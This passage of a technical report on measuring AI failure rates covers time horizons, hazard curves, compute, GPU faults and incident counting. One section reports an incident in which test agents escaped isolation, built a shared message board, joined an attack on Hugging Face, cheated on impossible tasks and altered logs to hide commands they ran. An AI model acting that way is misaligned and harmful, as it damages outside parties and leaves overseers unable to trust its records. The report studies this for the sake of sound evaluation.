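The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and its agents did worse on messier tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. For example, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none require the agent to deal with other agents.

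Records from real work support the concern about realism. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. Faisal reports that the 80% horizon in this comparison was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not compare the same tasks under two conditions.

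### A half-life for agents

A horizon gives the chance of success at one task length. Predicting the chance at other lengths requires knowing how the risk of failure grows with human working time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the simplest rule, a constant hazard for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this rule, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon would work like a radioactive half-life.

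Under Ord's rule, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it must succeed on both days. The rule also implies that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

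Even if the rule were exactly right, dividing failures by human hours would not give a constant rate, because a run can fail only once. In the example, 100 tasks of 15 minutes would produce 16 failures in 25 human hours, or 0.64 per hour. One hundred four-hour tasks would produce 94 failures in 400 human hours, or 0.23 per hour. The longer tasks look almost three times as safe although the hazard is the same. Dividing −ln(success rate) by the task's length gives 0.69 per hour in both cases.

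Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. In METR's data, about half of human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would predict 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the graph mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

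### Hamilton's Weibull curves

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard can rise or fall. The chance of success is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

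This table shows what the different curves imply for someone or something that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | METR's logistic curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 25% |
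| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 16% |

Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He wrote that a more flexible curve always fits better, but that he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. Agents should therefore do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

OpenAI's internal records show the same slow decline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard, doubling the task length would have cut 46% to about 21%. In March, the rates for the shorter and longer tasks were 23% and 13%, whereas a constant hazard would have given 5% for the longer tasks.

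The data are much less informative about very reliable performance. The Weibull and logistic columns for agents are almost the same at 15 minutes and at two hours, and Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models. Yet for the agent in the table, the 99% horizon would be about 3 seconds under the Weibull curve, 12 seconds under the logistic curve and 52 seconds with a constant hazard. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does on METR's data. Because neither curve can be relied on at this level, a tester who needs to know the task length at which an agent fails one time in a hundred has to measure it on many short tasks.

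### Why the curve cannot show how the hazard changes

METR measures different tasks, never one task at several lengths, and tasks that take people the same time may not be equally hard for an agent. The curve therefore may not describe what happens during a task, which is how Hamilton and Ord read it.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that this makes the curve's shape ambiguous. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, and half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, while the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

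| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks, one run succeeds | All tasks, two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 38% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 25% | under 0.01% | 13% | 3% |

An analyst who saw only the one-run column would conclude that 45% of runs fail in the first hour, 29% of the rest in the second, and about 19% an hour over the next two. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed by then, and the successes come from the easy ones. Demographers have long known the same effect in death rates, where the frail die first. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

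Zhao proves a more general result about k, the shape of the hazard within a task, which has the same meaning as κ. If METR's logistic curve has steepness β, any k of at least β could have produced it, given the right spread of difficulty between tasks. With β at 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply, and measuring the same curve more precisely would not show which. Only a β above 1 settles the direction, because the hazard must then rise.

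### Running each task twice

The last column of the table shows how often two runs of the same task both succeed. For one-hour tasks this is 38%, the same as the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. Each entry in the column matches the one-run figure for tasks twice as long because, with a constant hazard, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing a two-hour task once.

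In Zhao's model, a task of length t has a chance of success

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k),

where Z is the task's own difficulty for the agent. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p², which doubles the exponent. Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/k) has the same effect. This holds whatever Z is, so it also holds for the average over all tasks, and the tester does not need to know how difficulty varies.

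The tester therefore draws one curve for single runs and another for pairs, and measures the distance between them in doublings of human time. That distance is 1/k. A distance of one doubling means a constant hazard, more than one means a falling hazard, and less than one means a rising hazard. If every task were either always or never solved, the curves would coincide. Zhao also shows that the test for whether the hazard rises or falls works without the Weibull form. If the average hazard never rises as the task goes on, the distance can't be less than one doubling.

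#### Assumptions

The method requires the two runs to be independent for a given task. If runs launched together share a server fault, they fail together, the two curves move closer and the hazard falsely appears to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, at least an hour apart.

The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and the one-run curve must be logistic. Nguyen and Fithian found that success hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which raises doubts about the second condition. Zhao's counts changed little when tasks under 8 minutes were removed, but much of the flat stretch, from 8 to 30 minutes, was still in the data.

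The remaining assumption, which cannot be tested with METR's data, is that a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for three more hours. Without it, k cannot be interpreted as the shape of the hazard within a task.

#### Results for METR's two releases

Zhao applied the method to METR's public records of individual runs. The first release, TH1.0, has 170 tasks, and TH1.1, from January 2026, has 228. They share 155 tasks, so TH1.1 is not an independent check on TH1.0. The table counts the frontier models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) for which the test points to a rising hazard, meaning that the 95% interval for 1/k lies entirely below one.

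| Runs or tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

No model in either release had an interval for 1/k entirely above one, so the repeated runs do not support a falling hazard. For GPT-5 in TH1.1, 1/k was about 0.46, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.76. At that value, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task of about 1 hour 23 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the equivalent single task would be two hours long.

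The evidence for a rising hazard is fairly consistent in TH1.0 and much weaker in TH1.1, where it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Splitting the tasks into timed and estimated ones leaves fewer data in each group and wider intervals, which may explain some of the zeros. But the estimates also changed. The median of 1/k over all eligible models was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with the timed tasks and 0.98 with the estimated ones. Zhao suggests two possible causes, a different mix of tasks and errors in the human times, but doesn't establish either.

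Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of four runs instead of two. The horizon at which all four succeed was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. That analysis used the same METR data, so it confirms the arithmetic but adds little independent support for the conclusion.

A k above 1 may mean that mistakes compound as a task goes on, so the hazard rises during the run. It may instead mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, with no change in risk during the run. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points, which would distinguish these explanations.

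### Equal human time, unequal difficulty

Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in how reliably a model completes them. METR reports repeated runs of GPT-5 on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose an AI system always succeeded on a third of the tasks of a given length, always failed on another third, and succeeded half the time on the rest. Its average success rate would be 50%, and two runs of a randomly chosen task would both succeed 42% of the time. If human time captured everything that made a task hard, the system would have a 50% chance on every task of that length, and two runs would both succeed only 25% of the time. A tester who ran each task once would see a 50% success rate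 in both cases and could not tell them apart.

The figures of 42% and 25% correspond to an intraclass correlation of 0.67. By the formula for repeated questions, six runs of one task then estimate the average success rate only about as well as 1.4 runs of separate tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement between repeated runs across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if success depended only on human time and runs were independent.

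The 50% average can therefore mislead a user. An office that gives an agent the same two-hour job every week will probably see it succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time. The average applies to an office that gives the agent a different job each week, provided those jobs resemble METR's.

Human time can also stop tracking difficulty. The 2-to-30-minute tasks in METR's suite were about equally hard for AI, so Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tester who weighted runs by human minutes would give a 30-minute task fifteen times the weight of a 2-minute one, although the risk of failure was nearly the same. Human time is therefore not an ideal time scale over that range. It can be a worse measure outside software, where Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of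 a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

To test human working time as a unit, an evaluator can group tasks that take people about the same time and run each at least twice, at different times. If the rate at which both of two runs succeed is higher than the square of the single-run success rate, the tasks differ in ways that human working time doesn't capture. The evaluator can then split the group by kind of work and see whether the gap between those two rates shrinks. OpenAI's records suggest that it often would. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Those figures combine tasks of all lengths, so some of the difference may still come from length.

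## Compute, parallel agents and calendar time across a deployment

The time a human needs to complete a task is the same whichever agent attempts it, but the compute used depends on the agent's settings and hardware. Developers record compute carefully because they pay for it, which makes it a convenient unit for failure rates, but it suits hardware failures better than model failures.

### Operations, chip-hours and cost

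Developers count compute in operations, chip-hours or money. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

The ratios between these counts change when the hardware changes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used to compare chips by their operations per second. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch's model agent sends requests containing 262,000 tokens that the chip has already processed and stored and about 1,000 new tokens. For these requests, one Nvidia GB300 chip should do the work of eight older H200 chips. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed.

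An agent moved from H200 to GB300 chips could therefore fail up to eight times as often per chip-hour while customers saw no difference, just as Malaiya's program failed more often per second on a faster computer. Failures per dollar also rise when prices fall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

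The number of operations a request takes depends on the length of its input and output, not on the speed or price of the chip. Epoch AI models a general query as 8,000 tokens of input and a long agent request as 128,000, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The agent request has 16 times as much input to process, unless the provider has stored the results of processing most of it.

With many models, the user can also choose how much the model reasons before answering. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on the same 161 tasks at different reasoning settings. In this table, a task counts as failed unless the agent passed it in all three attempts.

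| Model and setting | Tasks failed | Output tokens per run | Failed tasks per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low | 42.2% | 2,381 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 39.8% | 5,518 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 67.7% | 1,659 | 136 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 44.1% | 4,342 | 34 |

Moving GPT-5.4 from its low to its high setting reduced failed tasks by only 6% but cut the failure rate per token by 59%, mostly because the model used more tokens. The same change reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures by about a third and its failure rate per token by three-quarters. Compute is hard to predict even at a fixed setting. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, found that token and compute use varied widely between runs of the same agent.

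### Hardware faults in training runs

Compute is a much better unit for faults in the chips themselves. To train a large model, developers keep thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) working in step for weeks, and a single faulty GPU can stop the whole job. Each GPU can break in any given hour, so the expected number of faults should grow with GPU-hours.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, reports 466 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, 419 of them unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The exposure was 21.2 million GPU-hours, which gives about 20 unexpected interruptions per million GPU-hours.

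*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for two older models, BLOOM and OPT, and *TrainMover* (2024) gives figures for a job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) adds newer data from Meta. The last column converts all the figures to the same unit, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

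| Training job | GPUs | Interruptions per day | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (GPU failures only) | 384 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 16 to 31 |
| OPT | 992 | 3 | 120 |
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 3 | 124 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 8 | 20 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 9 | 12 |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | 80 | 33 |

Interruptions per day vary more than 500-fold across these jobs, while interruptions per million GPU-hours vary about tenfold. Normalizing by GPU-hours removes much of the variation, even though the jobs used different generations of chips and counted somewhat different events.

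The remaining differences matter for forecasts. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes. A cluster of that size spans several buildings, and the extra network equipment may explain part of the gap. With an interruption every 18 minutes, a job that stops for 10 minutes each time trains for only 8 minutes of every 18, or 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by restarting only the part of the cluster that contained the fault.

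Faults also cluster: Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, so the interruption count overstates the number of faulty servers. Meta has also learned to isolate misbehaving GPUs quickly. Faulty GPU computation has fallen from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth, at 7.4%, which is the kind of reliability growth that software testers look for.

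Two failure rates in the same unit are not comparable if they count different kinds of failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteDance's record of 38,236 explicit failures over three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is 91 times as many failures as Llama 3 had over almost the same exposure, about 21 million GPU-hours. If every failure had stopped the same job, it would have stopped every three and a half minutes on average, yet the system spent 97% of its time training. ByteDance was probably counting many faults that stopped little or nothing.

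### How results change with the budget

Extra compute can both raise and lower the number of failures caused by the model itself. It gives an agent more opportunities to do something harmful, but it also helps the agent finish its task. If a tester counts unfinished tasks as failures, the total may therefore fall as compute increases, and a constant failure rate per unit of compute cannot describe that decline.

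The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the size of the second effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than is usual in published tests. They let each model submit answers repeatedly and replaced old parts of long runs with summaries, so that a run could continue after its text no longer fit in the model's memory.

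Larger token budgets helped substantially on some tests and only a little on others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% only with 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

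The missing successes matter most when a success is the dangerous event. One AISI exercise, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded no completions, however many runs there were. The rule of three would then give a low upper limit on the completion rate, valid only for runs capped at that length.

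AISI also found that agents run out of budget first on the longest tasks. The tokens an agent needs grow as a power of human working time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore lowers the measured time horizon. For the leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget.

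Evidence from other testers is mixed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one weak model solved barely 5% of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by 150,000 tokens and gained almost nothing up to 5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. Most models levelled off after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. On a defensive benchmark, where agents investigate an attack from system records, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. The extra spending often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key piece of evidence.

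Both studies took completed runs and counted a success only if the agent had reached it within a given limit, so one long run gave a result for every smaller limit. Any tester with logs can do the same without new runs. The method assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget, which may be false for an agent that knows the limit.

The same budget can also cover one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting it worked best on questions the model could answer without tools and worst on tasks where the agent had to build on its own earlier work. A total of 10 million tokens therefore does not fully describe exposure unless the tester also gives the number of runs.

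### Many agents at once

Companies now run agents in large groups, so the chance that a single run fails may matter less than the chance that at least one does. As with messages in a conversation, if each of N runs fails independently with probability F, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − F)^N. With F at 1%, the chance is 10% for 10 runs, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. Those 1,000 runs would produce about 10 failures on average.

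Agents that share a model, a server or a set of instructions may fail together. In every row of this table, each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing, so the long-run average is 10 failures.

| How the agents fail | Chance of at least one failure | Average number when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.996% | 10 |
| Together, in groups of 10 | 63% | 16 |
| Together, in groups of 100 | 10% | 105 |
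| All together | 1% | 1,000 |

When agents' failures are dependent, incidents are rarer but each involves more failures. An operator who can repair ten small mistakes a day may prefer independent failures, while one who needs long periods without any failure may prefer dependent ones. Testing one agent at a time gives the same 1% failure rate for every row, so it cannot show which row applies.

Shared failures also weaken safeguards that rely on several agents. If three agents check the same work and each misses an error 1 time in 100, all three will miss it once in a million times if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if they always miss the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they all fail.

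#### Agents that influence each other

Agents that communicate can change each other's chance of failing, which is a stronger form of dependence than sharing a cause of failure. The best-documented case is the message board that OpenAI's agents set up during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined it for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

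OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another. Some, usually those with an impossible task, looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents in a shared software store. One set up a message board there. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

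An agent's chance of joining the attack depended mostly on whether it had found the board, so the failures could not have been independent. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 2.3% of them joined, and a random group of 533 would contain about 12 attackers. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the board once the attack was under way, and more than 90% of them quickly joined.

Agents also influenced one another outside the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents persuaded others to try experiments that might ruin the persuaded agents' own tasks when those agents had little budget left, and several runs crashed as a result. Even an ordinary count of failed tasks would therefore include failures that other agents had caused.

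The number of agents running at once may matter as much as the total number of runs. A group of 1,000 agents contains about 500,000 possible pairs, and a group of 2,000 contains about 2 million. If harm came from contacts between pairs, doubling the group would quadruple the harm, whereas running two separate groups of 1,000 would only double it. No published test seems to have varied group size to find out whether harm grows with the number of pairs or the number of agents.

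Exposure may be hard to log in such cases. Agents on the board developed ways to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale examples in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A tester who counts tool calls should take the count from the system that executes them, where the agent cannot edit it.

#### One failure or 700

The attack on Hugging Face counts as one failure if exposure is measured by the number of such tests OpenAI has run, and as 700 if it is measured by the number of agents. Hugging Face needs the first count to estimate how often to expect an attack like this. An operator who already knows that agents can reach a shared board needs the second to estimate how many would join an attack.

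Treating the 700 as independent evidence would be a mistake. The Poisson model would then put the rate of joining at 2.3% of agents launched, give or take about 7% of that figure, and would predict between about 650 and 750 attackers in the next test of the same size. In practice, that test would probably produce hundreds of attackers if the agents found a way to communicate, and few or none if they did not. If the whole attack counts as one event in one test, it is consistent with any average from 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per test.

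A failure register can give each incident one entry and record how many agents took part. Analysts can then estimate separately how often incidents happen and how large they become.

### From a rate to a yearly count

A regulator or an insurer usually wants to know how many failures to expect in a year, which is the failure rate times that year's exposure. The rate comes from a test, but the exposure is a forecast of use, and different measures of use are growing at different speeds. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, about 1.5 times as many. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. Raw compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew by a factor of 2.6.

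Suppose AI systems caused 1,000 failures of some kind in the first year. The forecast for the second depends on which rate stays constant.

| Rate that stays constant | Growth in exposure | Failures in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Per weekly user | 1.5 times | 1,500 |
| Per unit of raw compute | 2.6 times | 2,600 |
| Per unit of agent capacity | 4.6 times | 4,600 |

The user count covers one product, while the capacity figure covers all AI chips sold so far, including those not used to run agents. But the gap in growth also appears within one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, more than a fourfold increase. OpenAI uses part of this compute for research and training.

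Which forecast is better depends on how the new capacity is used. If it goes into more agent runs of the same kind, failures should grow with the number of runs, and the forecast in the third row may be close. If it goes into longer reasoning on the same questions, a rate per query is more likely to hold. A count of weekly users also misses increases in how often people use AI, and Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled.

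Forecasters should also be careful about extending the trend, because Epoch expects the growth in agent capacity to slow. This is partly because the move to the GB300's generation of chips brought an unusually large gain, multiplying the capacity of each chip by about 8. The next move, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, should multiply it by about 2.2.

### Changes that come with the date

Software testers stopped measuring failure rates in calendar time because a program does not fail when nobody runs it. Calendar time still matters for a deployed AI system because some changes in its failure rate happen on a particular date, regardless of how much people use it.

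Test results for one version of an AI system may be weak evidence about the next. Two deployments with a million queries each are therefore not equivalent if one took a week on a single version and the other took a year and went through ten versions.

Attackers also improve with time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the cyber capabilities of the best freely downloadable models are 6 to 7 months behind those of the best closed ones. A chatbot left unchanged for a year will therefore face attackers with better tools by the end of it, and its failure rate per query may rise. The July attack shows the same effect within days. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to make the company's servers reveal data. After another agent confirmed the method, hundreds of agents turned to the attack. An agent launched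 on 8 July and one launched on 11 July had very different chances of taking part, even if they ran for the same length of time.

Users also change over time, as new groups arrive and regular users try harder tasks. A developer can separate this from changes in the system by running a fixed set of tests at regular intervals. Princeton University recommends such repeated tests to catch an agent that has silently become worse. If the failure rate in use rises while results on the fixed tests stay level, the cause is more likely to be new users or new attacks, which the tests do not cover.

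Calendar time is also the natural unit for the people who bear the harm. Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and detected no increase. Such a survey gives a rate per person over a period, even if nobody knows how many agents were running. It cannot separate incidents that involved AI from the rest, and sampling error could hide a small rise.

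### Incident reports without exposure

Public lists of AI incidents give dates but rarely record how much the systems were used. Pan and colleagues mention a report for the Australian government in which Deloitte cited nonexistent references, and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Nobody has published how many consultants' reports AI helped to write, or how many questions the chatbot answered correctly. Pan and colleagues therefore use these incidents to classify the causes of failures and decline to calculate rates from them.

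A trend in the number of reports is no easier to interpret. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year and 200 in the next. If use grew 1.5 times, the failure rate rose by a third. If use grew 4.6 times, the rate fell by 57%. The number of reports also depends on how many failures anyone notices and reports, so

reported incidents = failure rate × exposure × share of failures reported.

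A law that makes companies report incidents could double the number of reported incidents in a year even if neither the failure rate nor the amount of use changed. The mix of reported causes may also mislead, since journalists are more likely to write about a chatbot that insults a customer than one that gets a delivery date wrong.

An incident list can still set a lower limit on a rate if someone knows the largest plausible exposure. If 200 genuine incidents came from at most 1 billion runs, the rate is at least 1 in 5 million runs, and any unreported incidents would make it higher. Pan and colleagues want registries to publish the number of systems in use, their task-hours or their tool calls alongside the incidents.

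## How an evaluation report should choose and justify its unit

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is a structured collection of publicly reported agent failures. Users cannot derive attack-success rates or vendor rankings from it because public reports leave out exposure. An evaluator who runs a test can record exposure from the start, but still has to choose a main unit and give readers enough information to judge the choice.

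### The failure and the decision

The evaluator first writes down what counts as a failure and which decision the rate will inform. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also starts with the purpose, because the purpose affects every later choice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published it as guidance for outside testers.

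The same rate can be acceptable for one purpose and not another. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person reviews its work but inadequate when it acts alone.

A rate is useful for a decision only if the reader can estimate the exposure to multiply it by.

| Decision | Main unit | What the reader multiplies the rate by |
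|---|---|---|
| Whether to give an agent a list of jobs | Runs, by kind of job | Number of jobs of each kind |
| How long an agent may work before a person checks it | Steps up to the first failure | Planned step limit |
| Whether a chatbot handles dangerous requests safely | Messages containing such a request | Expected number of those messages |
| How many spare chips a training job needs | GPU-hours | Chips times planned hours |

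### Several measures for every run

The evaluator should log several measures of exposure, even though only one will be the main unit, because they often can't be reconstructed later. For an agent, the log should include the tool calls, the tokens read and written, the working time, and the point where any failure happened. It should also include the date and the versions of the model, instructions and tools.

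*CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents that build software with a visual interface, shows that recording both time and tokens is practical. It records the agent's working time and separate counts of input, stored input and output tokens. Final token counts exist for 718 of the 720 single-attempt runs on web tasks. On mobile tasks, each agent was limited to 60 model responses and 2,700 seconds.

These measures also give conversion factors, such as the average number of tool calls per run, but these may not carry over from one field to another. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) keeps human working time separate from the number of steps an agent needs, because a pilot study found that the two can diverge a lot between fields.

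### A main unit that the failure cannot change

The main unit should be one that the user or the test design fixes in advance, such as runs or customer requests, because failing can change how many tokens a model uses. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model typically used up its token limit on tasks it failed, while another stopped long before reaching it. The two used similar numbers of tokens on tasks they solved.

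Even a careful comparison may not show what caused a difference. Shen and colleagues compared the output tokens of failing and passing attempts at the same round of a programming task, which removes the effect of longer histories in later rounds. But they warn that a difficult state of the code could cause both the failure and the extra effort.

A run also needs a fixed meaning, including how many retries it allows, and Bouke would have evaluators apply the same definition throughout.

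### A check on runs of a different length

The evaluator then checks whether the main unit predicts failures in data not used to choose it. Holding back a random quarter of the runs is not enough, because those runs would have about the same average length as the others. The rates per run and per token would then predict about the same number of failures, and both units would pass the check.

The evaluator should hold back the longest tasks, estimate the failure rate per unit from the shorter ones for each candidate unit, and compare the predictions with the results on the held-back tasks. Tasks should be sorted by something known before the run, such as the size of the input files. Sorting by tokens used would make long tasks look riskier than they are, because the long group would include runs that grew long after they failed and started looping.

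The slope and dispersion tests can be part of the same check, but they need enough failures to be informative.

### A worked report

Suppose an energy company wants to know whether its AI agent can correct customers' bills without a clerk checking each one. Any account change outside the request counts as a failure. Before testing, the evaluator chooses runs as the main unit, because the company knows how many bills it has to correct. The agent then fails 8 times in 4,000 runs, which use 200,000 tool calls and 6 billion tokens in total.

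| Unit | Failure rate | 95% interval | Predicted failures per 1,000 runs if runs are three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2.0 per 1,000 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 2 |
| Tool calls | 4.0 per 100,000 | 1.7 to 7.9 | 6 |
| Tokens | 1.3 per billion | 0.6 to 2.6 | 6 |

The average run has 50 tool calls and 1.5 million tokens, so all three rates predict the same number of failures for runs of that length. The company expects real runs to have three times as many tool calls and tokens, because its real customers have longer billing histories than the test customers. The per-run rate predicts 2 failures per 1,000 of these longer runs, while the per-token rate predicts 6. The choice of unit is therefore a claim about how failures grow with the length of a run.

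"Three times as long" also needs a unit. If the agent rereads its whole history at every step, 150 calls would use about nine times as many tokens as 50, and the per-token rate would predict nearly 18 failures per 1,000 runs.

#### Kinds of case

The evaluator also reports the results separately for the two kinds of case in the test.

| Kind of case | Runs | Tokens | Failures | Per 1,000 runs | Per billion tokens |
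|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter corrections | 3,000 | 2.1 billion | 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Disputed bills | 1,000 | 3.9 billion | 6 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

If half of the company's cases were disputed bills instead of a quarter, the overall rate would be 3.3 failures per 1,000 runs. Disputed bills have nine times the failure rate of other cases per run but only 1.6 times the rate per token. This suggests that the length of the runs explains part of the difference, although disputed bills may also be harder in other ways.

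#### The pilot

A pilot with longer runs can test the claim directly. The evaluator keeps the same mix of cases but uses customers with longer histories. With 2,000 runs, the per-run rate predicts 4 failures and the per-token rate predicts 12. The chance of seeing 8 or more failures is about 91% if the per-token prediction is right and about 5% if the per-run prediction is right.

Suppose the pilot has 11 failures in 2,000 runs and 9 billion tokens. The failure rate has risen from 2.0 to 5.5 per 1,000 runs but has barely changed per billion tokens, from 1.3 to 1.2. If the failure rate per run were the same in both groups, the chance of at least 11 of the 19 failures falling in the pilot would be about 2%.

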